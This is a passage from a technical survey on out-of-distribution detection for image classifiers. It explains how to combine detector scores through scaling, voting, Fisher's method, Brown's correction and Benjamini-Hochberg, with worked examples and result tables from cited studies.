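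ReAct can fail when paired with some training recipes. It clips unusually high feature activations before computing energy, because OOD images tend to produce such activations in a conventionally trained network. With the original ResNet-50, it wrongly accepted 16.8% of iNaturalist images. This rose to 40.5% when the network was trained on blends of two images (MixUp), and to 58.5% when it was trained on images with patches pasted in from other images (CutMix). A recipe that combines both with further regularisation raised it to 88.6%, although that network was the most accurate of the four, at 80.9% against 76.2% for the original. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes compress the features and change the activation pattern that ReAct relies on.

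Specialist detectors such as ReAct depend more on the size of activations than generalists do. SCALE, which rescales the activations, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers, lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average relative to the original network. The main experiments cover one architecture, though a smaller check with four vision transformers gave similar results. Someone with an unusual network and no OOD data therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a score, but using several can reduce the risk of depending on a poor one.

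### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores have different units, so adding them directly rarely makes sense. Yang and colleagues combine energy, which typically lies between 5 and 30, with a cosine similarity between −1 and 1 that measures whether h⊥ points in the usual direction for the predicted class. Suppose in-distribution inputs have an average energy of 15 with a standard deviation of 4, and an average cosine of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new input has an energy of 17 and a cosine of 0.2, its energy is only half a standard deviation above average, but its cosine is four standard deviations below.

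The raw average is 8.6, above the in-distribution average of 7.8, so the input looks more familiar than a typical in-distribution one. The cosine has almost no influence here. Even if it were −1, its lowest possible value, the raw average would still be 8.0.

Three kinds of scaling are common. Min-max scaling computes (s − min) / (max − min), so that every score runs from 0 to 1. A z-score, (s − μ) / σ, counts standard deviations from the in-distribution mean. Quantile scaling replaces a score with the share of in-distribution inputs that score no higher. The table applies each to the example. The cut-off is the average above which 95% of in-distribution inputs lie, assuming the two scores are independent and normally distributed.

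| Scaling | Energy | Cosine | Average | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 4.5 | accept |
| Min-max | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.46 | accept |
| z-score | 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.75 | −1.16 | reject |
| Quantile | 0.69 | 0.00003 | 0.35 | 0.16 | accept |

Min-max scaling gives the scores equal ranges, but in-distribution cosines fill only a small part of their range, so even a cosine far from its usual values differs from them by a small number after scaling. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers, because one extreme value can stretch the range. *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reduces this problem by clipping the extreme percentiles first. The quantile average accepts the input because a quantile can't go below zero, so a cosine four standard deviations below the mean counts hardly more than a cosine two standard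 deviations below it.

Only the z-score preserves how far a score is from the mean. That is an advantage here, but it can be misleading when a score has a long lower tail, because values four standard deviations below the mean may then be fairly common among good inputs. Quantiles account for such a tail. Both methods need only in-distribution data.

### Simple rules

After scaling, a rule has to turn the scores into one decision. The minimum rule rejects an input when any score is below its cut-off, and the maximum rule rejects it only when all the scores are. With the z-scores of 0.5 and −4, the minimum is −4, which is below the minimum rule's cut-off of −1.95, so that rule rejects the input. The maximum is 0.5, which is above the maximum rule's cut-off of −0.76, so that rule accepts it. With the same cut-off, the minimum rule would raise more false alarms than the maximum rule. If two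 independent detectors each reject 5% of good inputs, the minimum rule rejects 9.75% of them, so each detector may reject only about 2.5% to keep the total at 5%.

The mean lies between these extremes. Yang and colleagues add the two z-scores and describe the sum as a rule that rejects an input if either score is abnormal, which is only roughly true because a high score can compensate for a low one. If the energy z-score were 3 instead of 0.5, the mean would be −0.5 and the input would pass.

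Their method reached an average AUROC of 84.9% over the five networks, compared with 80.6% for energy and 83.6% for a normalised version of the Mahalanobis score. They argue that the two scores fail almost independently because the scores come from perpendicular parts of the features. But perpendicular parts can still vary together, and energy also uses the other classes' logits, which depend partly on h⊥. The modest measured correlation between the scores, 0.30 to 0.40, is better evidence for the claim.

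A weighted sum can favour the more reliable scores, but someone has to choose the weights. Using equal weights means treating every detector as equally reliable on every input. *TriScore* adjusts the weights for each input according to how far each of its three scores goes beyond its usual range on in-distribution data.

Another option is to multiply the scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) converts a detector's score into the share of in-distribution inputs that look at least as unusual, then multiplies that share by a score for how well the image's content satisfies logical rules. Fisher's method, a classical statistical test, also multiplies such shares. In the energy and cosine example, the product is 0.69 × 0.00003, or about 0.00002. This is far below the cut-off of 0.0087, so multiplying the quantiles rejects the input that averaging them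 accepted.

### The Multi-Method Ensemble

Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble combines scores with feature truncation, which means altering the features before scoring so that OOD inputs stand out more. ReAct's clipping is one example. The ensemble uses two others: SCALE, and VRA, which suppresses both very low and very high activations and amplifies those in the middle. It works in three steps:

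1. Extract the features and make truncated versions of them with SCALE and VRA.
2. Compute several scores, including energy on the SCALE features and ViM on the VRA features. ViM combines energy with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. A score that uses the distance to the nearest class average gets the unaltered features, because truncation distorts distances.
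3. Merge the scores into one number, together with a factor of 2 if two ways of classifying the input agree and 1 if they don't.

The two classifications in the last step are the class with the largest logit and the class whose average features are nearest to the image's features. For a vision transformer, they agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but on only 43% to 66% of the images in four OOD datasets. Disagreement between these classifications resembles disagreement between networks, but measuring it requires only one network.

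Rakotoarivony tested the ensemble with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a DenseNet and six OOD datasets for each. The ImageNet tests used a convolutional network (BiT) and a vision transformer, with iNaturalist, Places, SUN (also scenes) and Textures as the OOD datasets. The table compares the ensemble's average FPR95 with that of the best existing method in each case. ASH removes small activations and rescales the rest.

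| Training data and network | Best existing method | FPR95 (%) | Ensemble FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ViM | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | ViM | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet, BiT | ASH | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | VRA with energy | 27.1 | 26.1 |

The gain is large in two cases and about one point in the others. Consistency may be the greater benefit. ASH, the best existing method on BiT, let through 93.8% of OOD images with the vision transformer, while the ensemble did well on both networks. Specialised methods often beat the ensemble on particular datasets, though. On Textures with BiT, for instance, ViM let through 4.6% and the ensemble 7.7%. Rakotoarivony acknowledges that the usual protocol, which uses the test data to choose settings, may not suit real applications. But the results changed little as the two main settings varied, and the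 ensemble also led on near and far OOD datasets that were not used to choose them.

The paper also offers a proof that combining scores helps, but the proof does not show that detection improves, so the evidence for the ensemble comes from the experiments. The paper defines the quality of a score as the gap between its averages on in-distribution and OOD inputs. If scores vary together at least as strongly on in-distribution inputs as on OOD ones, the gap for their product is at least as large as the largest individual gap, after suitable rescaling. But a larger gap need not mean better detection. For example, doubling a score doubles its gap but leaves the ranking of inputs, and therefore AUROC and FPR95, unchanged.

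### Regions in several dimensions

Novello and colleagues keep the d scores separate at first, treating them as a point in d-dimensional space, and look for a region of points to reject. The region must be monotone, meaning that a rejected input stays rejected if it becomes more unusual on one score and stays the same on the others. They fit the region on in-distribution inputs in four ways.

**Majority vote** sets each detector's threshold at the same false-alarm rate and rejects an input if at least half of the detectors reject it.

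**The empirical distribution function** gives the share of in-distribution reference inputs that are no more unusual than the new input on every score. The detector rejects the new input if this share is high. For example, if 970 of 1,000 reference inputs are no more unusual than the new input on each of two scores, the share is 97%.

**Copulas** estimate the same share with a formula instead of by counting. A copula is a function that describes how the scores depend on one another, and the formula combines it with a curve fitted to each score. Novello and colleagues were surprised that the best copula for sets of more than two scores was the one that ignores dependence and multiplies the individual shares.

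**Centre-outward quantiles** generalise percentiles. The method places reference points on nested spheres and matches them to the in-distribution score points to minimise the total squared distance. A score point matched to an outer sphere gets a high quantile. A new input gets the average quantile of its five nearest score points.

These rules can reach different decisions on the same input. In the energy and cosine example, the cosine is more unusual than that of 99.997% of in-distribution inputs, but the energy is more unusual than that of only 31%. The copula that multiplies these shares gives 0.31, well below the cut-off of about 0.70, so it accepts the input. The earlier rule rejected the input because it multiplied the opposite shares, those of inputs at least as unusual. The distribution-function rules more readily reject inputs that are moderately unusual on every score than inputs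 that are extreme on just one.

The experiments used 28 scores, with ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet classes. A search started from the best individual scores and added others step by step, up to four in total. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
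|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 90.7 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| Majority vote | 90.7 | 95.6 | 80.6 | 89.1 | 84.5 | 94.8 |
| Empirical distribution | 90.7 | 96.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Copulas | 90.7 | 96.8 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 85.1 | 95.8 |
| Centre-outward | 90.7 | 96.4 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 95.3 |

Combining scores improved results by 1.8 to 4.1 points on far OOD and by less than 2 points on near OOD, although another search procedure raised the near OOD result for ImageNet-200 to 88.3%. The combination rule mattered less than which scores were combined. Even the majority vote achieved more than half of the best gain in most far OOD tests. The best sets of scores usually mixed the two families, such as nearest neighbours with energy for near OOD on CIFAR-10.

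But Novello and colleagues chose these sets using half of the OOD images from the same datasets they tested on. When they drew up the shortlist with substitute OOD data instead, the gains became less reliable. With the empirical distribution function, one search gave 82.4% on far OOD for CIFAR-100, compared with 86.6% for the best single score. They still used images from the test datasets to make the final choice from the shortlist, so the results don't show how well a selection would work without any such images.

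### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) choose scores according to why an input is uncertain. It can lie far from all training data (epistemic uncertainty) or be ambiguous between classes (aleatoric uncertainty). They propose rejecting an input if the estimated density of training data around it, taken for the class with the highest density, falls below one threshold, or if the entropy of the class probabilities exceeds another.

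Their toy example has two crescent-shaped classes and three clusters of OOD points. The Mahalanobis score detected only the cluster far from the training data, while softmax confidence detected points near the boundary between the classes. The third score was the error after compressing the features to their main directions of variation (principal component analysis, or PCA), and it detected two of the clusters. The fourth, the mix of classes among the nearest neighbours, detected the remaining one. At the usual threshold, softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score together detected 62.7% of the OOD points, PCA and the neighbour score detected 95.9%, and all four detected 99.6%.

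For images, they paired the Mahalanobis score with ODIN, and PCA with a different neighbour score. They replaced the either-or rule with a weighted sum and fitted its weights on a small sample of in-distribution and OOD images. The table shows the percentage of OOD images caught at the same threshold, using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives results for CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, such as butterflies, which resemble birds.

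| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | ImageNet | Similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 72.9 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 37.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 53.2 | 77.5 | 68.4 | 38.4 |
| Mahalanobis with ODIN | 77.0 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 47.5 |
| All four scores | 83.2 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis fail on different datasets, and combining them works better than using either alone on all four. Adding the other two scores improves the result by another 1 to 6 points. With a DenseNet, however, the four scores together caught 32.1% of the similar classes, while ODIN alone caught 35.1%. The result also depends on the data used to fit the weights. When Kaur and colleagues fitted them on adversarial examples instead of OOD images, the ensemble did worse than the Mahalanobis score alone in all three tests with a house-number classifier.

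### Redundant and harmful members

Suppose an OOD input lowers a z-score by 3 on average, with the same spread as for in-distribution inputs. At the usual threshold, this score detects 91% of OOD inputs. Averaging it with an equally good score whose variations are independent raises the detection rate to 99.5%, but if the two scores have a correlation of 0.95, the rate rises only to 92%. If the added score is independent but doesn't change on OOD inputs, the rate falls to 68%, because averaging halves the useful signal and adds noise.

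Experiments show both effects. Novello and colleagues found that using more than four scores didn't help and sometimes lowered AUROC. When Rakotoarivony extended the Multi-Method Ensemble with GEN, another score that uses the classifier's output, FPR95 with the vision transformer rose from 26.1% to 29.8%. NNGuide, which multiplies energy by a nearest-neighbour similarity, improved on energy by 30 points with BiT. With the vision transformer, though, it missed 46.1% of OOD images, compared with 29.1% for energy alone. The nearest-neighbour part probably caused this, since that score also did badly with a vision transformer in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

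Fitted weights can limit the damage from a useless score. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, PCA alone detected only 2.5% of house numbers, fewer than random rejection would at the same threshold. The weighted sum that included PCA still detected 90.9%, more than any of its four scores did alone. An equal-weight average can't reduce the influence of a useless score, so including one is a greater risk when no OOD examples are available to reveal it.

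## Combining detectors as statistical tests

The minimum rule rejects an input as soon as any detector does, so false alarms add up. If five independent detectors each accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of those inputs pass all five. If each detector instead rejects only about 1% of in-distribution inputs, 95% pass, but each detector then misses OOD inputs that it would have caught at the usual threshold. Statisticians face the same problem when they run several tests at once, and their rules also apply to detectors. Each detector tests the null hypothesis that the input is in-distribution.

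### From a score to a p-value

The p-value of an input is the share of in-distribution inputs that score as low or lower. Estimating it takes a calibration set: n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training. The usual formula is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 39 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than the new input, its p-value is (39 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.04. The added ones count the new input itself. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so its p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), it is valid for any detector and any number of calibration inputs, provided the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

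Training images make a poor calibration set. A network usually fits them more closely than other images, so a new in-distribution image can look unusual by comparison, which makes false alarms more frequent.

For a single detector, rejecting inputs with p ≤ 0.05 is the same as using the ordinary threshold. P-values are useful when there are several detectors, because they are all on the same scale and, for good inputs, all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

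The 5% limit is an average over all possible calibration sets, but Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that a user has only one. The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for 99 calibration inputs and 0.7 points for 999. They suggest a stricter cut-off. With 999 inputs, rejecting only when p ≤ 0.041 keeps the true rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

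### Fisher's statistic and Brown's correction

Suppose three detectors give an input the p-values 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. Fisher's method combines k p-values into

F = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Small p-values make F large, so a large F indicates an OOD input. If the input is good and the detectors are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which has mean 2k and variance 4k. Here F is 13.45 with 6 degrees of freedom. A good input gives an F at least this large about 3.6% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.036 and Fisher's method rejects the input at the 5% level.

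Detectors that examine the same image are rarely independent, because an odd but genuine photograph tends to get low scores from several of them. Correlation leaves the mean of F at 2k but raises its variance, so large values become more common among good inputs than the formula allows for. Brown's correction uses a rescaled chi-squared distribution, c·χ²(k′), that matches the mean and variance of F on in-distribution data:

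c = Var(F) / (2·E(F)) and k′ = 2·E(F)² / Var(F)

If the variance in the example were 24 instead of 12, c would be 2 and k′ would be 3. Looking up 13.45/2 = 6.73 with 3 degrees of freedom would give a combined p-value of 0.081, so the input would pass.

Matching the mean and variance controls the error rate only approximately. A more reliable method is to treat F as one more score and compute its conformal p-value from a second held-out set. This works regardless of how the detectors depend on one another. Neither method changes how F ranks inputs, so AUROC stays the same.

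### The Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli rules

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the input if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest is at most iα/k. For three detectors and α = 5%, the cut-offs are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. The p-values 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 are all above their cut-offs, so this rule accepts the input that Fisher's method rejected.

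Benjamini and Hochberg designed their rule for testing many separate hypotheses. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. When all the tests concern one in-distribution input, any rejection is mistaken, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of a false alarm. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), by Magesh and colleagues, uses this equivalence for a detector that applies a similar rule to conformal p-values.

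The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. With the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule, it holds under any dependence, but for k detectors the rule divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The divisor is 1.83 for three detectors and 3.25 for fourteen, so the rule becomes much less sensitive.

The next table gives each rule's combined p-value, which is the lowest significance level at which the rule would reject, for the input above and for an input with a single strong signal. The Cauchy combination averages tan(π(0.5 − pᵢ)), and correlation between the detectors has little effect on it when the combined p-value is small.

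| Rule | 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.80, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, assuming independence | 0.036 | 0.130 |
| Fisher with Brown's correction, variance doubled | 0.081 | 0.177 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.080 | 0.035 |

Fisher's method responds to moderate evidence from several detectors, while Benjamini-Hochberg responds to strong evidence from one. Which is better depends on how OOD inputs affect the detectors being combined, which has to be measured.

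### Fourteen scores from one network

*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 post-hoc scores, including softmax confidence, energy, ODIN, ReAct, ViM and the nearest-neighbour score. The method converts each score to a p-value using in-distribution data, combines the p-values with Fisher's formula, and sets the cut-off with Brown's correction. It doesn't need OOD data or weights for the individual scores.

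The main test used eight OOD datasets and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over all eight datasets and the AUROC for three of them, in percent. SSB-Hard contains classes closely related to those of ImageNet. MaxCos uses cosine similarity, and RMD is a variant of the Mahalanobis score.

| Method | Average | SSB-Hard | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8 | 75.8 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
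| Benjamini-Hochberg | 89.2 | 75.0 | 93.1 | 97.0 |
| Smallest p-value | 88.5 | 74.8 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| Largest p-value | 86.5 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 93.1 |
| MaxCos alone | 88.4 | 69.6 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| ReAct alone | 87.4 | 75.0 | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| RMD alone | 83.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |

RMD, ReAct and MaxCos are each the best single score on one of the three datasets shown, and each does much worse on another. Fisher's method is not the best on any dataset, but it is within about three points of the best score on each. Its average is 1.4 points higher than that of MaxCos, the best single score on average, and nobody could have known to choose MaxCos without OOD data.

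The statistical rule adds little to average performance. Averaging min-max scaled scores reached 89.1%, and averaging z-scores or quantiles reached 89.3%, compared with about 84% for a typical single score. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining scores at all. Fisher's method improves on a plain mean mainly because its cut-off has a known meaning.

With a large vision transformer, Fisher's method reached 96.1% and the Mahalanobis score alone reached 96.8%. But the Mahalanobis score was the worst of the 14 on the ResNet-50, at 69.6%, while Fisher's method was near the top on both networks.

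Dadalto and colleagues also evaluated every possible subset of the 14 scores. Larger subsets did better on average and in the worst case, and removing the worst score did not always help. The best set of four reached 91.4% and included GradNorm, which had the second-worst average AUROC. A weak score can evidently detect inputs that stronger ones miss. On SSB-Hard, a different set of four reached 79.7%, more than RMD alone. Finding these sets required labelled OOD data.

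The paper's decision formula, equation 11, is printed with its inequality reversed. It flags an input when the cumulative probability of F is at most α, where α is the share of good inputs to accept, such as 95%. Since F is large for OOD inputs, this would flag the most ordinary 95% of good inputs and accept the rest. The correct rule flags an input when the cumulative probability exceeds α. In the three-detector example that probability is 0.964, so it flags the input at α = 0.95, which agrees with the combined p-value of 0.036.

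The same statistic can be used on groups of inputs. Dadalto and colleagues compared the values of F in a small window of images with those of 1,000 reference images. With eight images per window, the method perfectly separated windows containing only OOD images from normal ones. With three, AUROC was 95.7% for images of unknown classes, compared with 95.5% for the best single score, and 94.3% for drawings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet classes, compared with 92.2%.

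### Channels and layers of one network

The p-values can also come from different parts of a network. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, monitor every channel, meaning every separate feature map, in all convolutional and dense layers:

1. Take the maximum of each channel's feature map and convert it to a p-value. Both unusually high and unusually low values count as evidence.
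2. Combine the channels within each layer with Simes's test, which rejects exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg rule makes at least one rejection. Convert the result to a p-value for the layer.
3. Combine the layers with Fisher's method, and calibrate the final statistic on held-out data.

On 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, this detector caught an average of 96.4% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms, while a version that used only the best single layer caught 64.7%. Using Fisher's method for both steps gave 95.3%, as did using Simes's test for both. Using Fisher's method across channels and Simes's test across layers gave 90.1%. This suggests that an OOD image usually disturbs many layers but only some of the channels in each. Strong correlation between channels would also explain why Fisher's method did worse at combining them.

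The weakest result was 83.7%, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, where GRAM detected 89.3%. Correlation between layers may explain this, because a DenseNet passes the features of earlier layers directly to later ones. Correlation makes Fisher's statistic vary more on in-distribution inputs, which raises the cut-off it has to exceed.

Each of these p-values compares the image with training images of one class, but the true class of a new image is unknown. One solution is to compute a p-value for every class and reject only if even the largest is at most α, which keeps the false-alarm rate within α. The tested detector uses only the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, the p-value refers to the wrong class, and Haroush and colleagues can guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most

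α · P(correct prediction) + P(wrong prediction)

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and α = 5%, this limit is 9.75%. The extra false alarms would fall on misclassified images, which a user may want to reject anyway. Even this guarantee does not cover the benchmark figures above, because Haroush and colleagues calibrated on training images to match earlier work. They report similar results from a valid version calibrated on held-out images.

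*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes one nearest-neighbour score per layer and compares several rules for combining the scores. The figures are FPR95 percentages for a ResNet-18, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.1 | 67.8 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10.7 | 45.6 |
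| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 10.6 | 45.5 |
| Cauchy combination | 9.5 | 41.6 |
| Fisher | 7.5 | 34.8 |

The cut-offs of the two Benjamini rules differ only by a constant factor, so the rules reject nearly the same images once both accept about 95% of good inputs. The stricter rule is therefore less sensitive only when a user relies on its guarantee instead of measuring the false-alarm rate.

The gains were much smaller for scores that use the classifier's output. In a network with classifiers at several depths, Fisher's method lowered the average FPR95 from 50.2% to 48.8% for softmax confidence and from 32.0% to 29.1% for energy. On house numbers, the FPR95 for energy worsened from 34.1% to 40.0%.

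Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores, using CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, and also found that Fisher's method outperformed Benjamini-Hochberg, with an average AUROC of 96.7% against 95.6%. Their own rule reached 96.8%. It converts the p-values to z-scores and squares the strongly negative ones, so a high score from one detector does little to cancel a low score from another.

### Several pretrained networks

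Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, take one p-value from each of several networks and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. They call the method ZODE. For CIFAR-10, they used seven networks with the nearest-neighbour score and compared four rules, all at a nominal level of 5%:

| Rule for rejecting an input | Good inputs accepted (%) | OOD inputs accepted (%) |
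|---|---|---|
| Any p-value is below 0.05 | 69.9 | 0.2 |
| The average p-value is below 0.05 | 100.0 | 27.9 |
| More than half of the p-values are below 0.05 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 95.0 | 3.8 |

The first rule accepts almost exactly the share of good inputs we would expect if the seven detectors were independent, 0.95⁷ = 69.8%. Its low acceptance rate for OOD inputs is of little use, since it also rejects three in ten good inputs. Benjamini-Hochberg meets the 95% target, but the majority vote is arguably better because it accepts nearly five percentage points more of the good inputs and only one point more of the OOD inputs. To rank the rules fairly, we would have to adjust each one until they all accepted the same share of good inputs.

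Xue and colleagues state a theorem that their method keeps at least the target share of good inputs if the networks' scores are independent. The printed proof contains an error, because its formula for a probability exceeds one when there are two or more networks. The result still follows from Simes's theorem.

Four of the OOD datasets also appear in the experiments by Li and colleagues, and the two papers report nearly the same results for an ordinary ResNet-18, so combining layers can be compared with combining networks. All rows use the nearest-neighbour score and show FPR95 in percent.

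| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, last layer | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, all layers, Fisher | 6.2 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| Contrastive ResNet-18, last layer | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Seven networks, Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The contrastive ResNet-18, one of the seven networks, is trained to bring images of the same class together in feature space and push other images away. By itself it does as well on average as all the layers of the ordinary network combined. Part of ZODE's success therefore comes from including one strong network, but the seven together still do far better on iSUN and Textures than that network alone.

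The results on ImageNet are less clear-cut. Five networks let through 28.1% of OOD images, compared with 36.5% for the best single network. But Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for four of the five networks by minimising the share of OOD images accepted, so the comparison benefits from tuning on OOD data. The ImageNet networks' false alarms also overlapped more. Rejecting an input when any network flagged it kept 88.5% of good inputs, whereas five independent detectors would keep 77%.

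### Generative models, and alarms over many inputs

The same statistics apply to models without classes. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and assigns each new image a likelihood. Likelihood alone can be a very bad detection score. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 7.6% for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on MNIST digits, meaning the digits almost always had a higher likelihood than the clothing images.

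Fisher's method can also combine the typicality test with Rao's score test. The typicality test measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average, in either direction. Rao's score test uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to measure how strongly the image would change the model's parameters. The two tests can complement each other. For example, samples from a standard normal distribution in many dimensions almost never lie near the origin, even though the density is highest there. The gradient is zero for an input at the origin, so Rao's test misses it, but the typicality test can detect it because its log-likelihood is far above average.

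For the model above, typicality had an AUROC of 83.1%, Rao's test 88.2%, and their combination 93.7%. For another model on the same data, typicality had an AUROC of 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing, and the combination had 86.0%, below the 91.1% of Rao's test alone. Fisher's method, like an equal-weight average, does not give less weight to an uninformative test.

Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule across test images instead of across detectors. Used this way, the rule limits the expected share of in-distribution images among those flagged, which addresses the problem that most alarms are false when OOD inputs are rare. However, this requires a much stricter cut-off. If the rule flags 100 of 10,000 images at a 5% limit, each flagged image must have a p-value of at most 100 × 0.05/10,000 = 0.0005, and a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 1,999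 calibration inputs.

The control worked for the models of clothing, but for models trained on CIFAR-10 it worked only above a certain limit. Another complication is that the images' p-values depend on one another when all the images share one calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* describes adjusted p-values that avoid this dependence.

### Why error control does not ensure detection

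A detector that ignores the input and draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 as its p-value has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% at the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it also catches only 5% of OOD inputs. Its p-values are still valid, because validity depends only on how they behave on in-distribution inputs. The calibration set contains no information about how OOD inputs will score.

Real detectors vary just as widely. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and the same 5% false-alarm rate, Reehorst and Schniter found detection rates from 4.3%, for a Mahalanobis score on ImageNet images, to 99.3%, for their combination of 24 scores on images of house numbers. The same combination detected only 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images.

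More calibration data would make the false-alarm rate more precise but would not solve this problem. Haroush and colleagues note that no test can be the most powerful against every kind of OOD input, so designing one requires some assumption about those inputs. Xue and colleagues show that detection becomes likely as the number of networks grows, but they assume that a fixed share of the networks can recognise the OOD input. If none can, adding more networks of the same kind does not help.

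Adding uninformative detectors can make the combined test miss more out-of-distribution inputs, even though the false-alarm rate stays controlled. If a fourth detector gives a p-value of 0.5 to the input with 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, Fisher's combined p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.062, and the input is no longer rejected at the 0.05 level. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a single p-value of 0.01 is enough for rejection with three detectors, but with fourteen it has to be below 0.0036 unless other detectors also give low values.

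Even the false-alarm guarantee applies only while good inputs resemble the calibration set. If a hospital replaces a scanner and the new images are slightly sharper, their p-values may no longer be uniform, and far more than 5% of usable scans could trigger an alarm. Restoring the guarantee would require a calibration set from the new scanner.

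## What the two detection problems share, and where the likeness ends

The tests in the previous section measure only how unusual a score is among good inputs, so they apply both to unfamiliar photographs and to familiar ones that someone has altered. Whether one score can detect both depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Common ground

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) treats both problems as failures of generalization. The "generalization envelope" contains the inputs on which a network makes reasonable decisions. The network's labels can't be trusted for either OOD inputs or adversarial examples. OOD inputs lie outside the distribution that the training data represent, or far out in its tail. Adversarial examples can lie there too, or close to a class boundary, or in "low probability pockets", which are small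 areas inside one class's region where training data were so sparse that the network assigned the wrong label.

In both problems, developers lack a representative sample of the inputs the detector must catch. Nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier was not trained on. A developer can generate any number of adversarial examples with FGSM or PGD, but these examples represent only those attacks, and an attacker may use a different one.

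Detectors for both problems also rely on the same indirect evidence, mainly the logits and the internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither high uncertainty nor a large feature distance is the same as being OOD. For instance, a blurred photograph of a known class can leave the classifier uncertain, and an animal of an unknown class can have nearly the same features as a known one. They conclude that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger models and more training data do not correct the mismatch. Adversarial example detection has the same weakness, since an attacker only has to make the signal look normal.

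### An attack turned round

Some OOD detectors even use the attacker's main tool, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. ODIN's adjustment of the input is an FGSM step in reverse. If S is the probability of the predicted class, the adjusted input is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

Liang and colleagues explain with a first-order approximation why this helps:

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x)‖₁

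The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD image start with the same score, but their gradient sums are 200 and 50. With ε = 0.001, the CIFAR-10 image's log-score rises by 0.2 and the OOD image's by 0.05, so a threshold can now separate them. Liang and colleagues found that in-distribution images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score.

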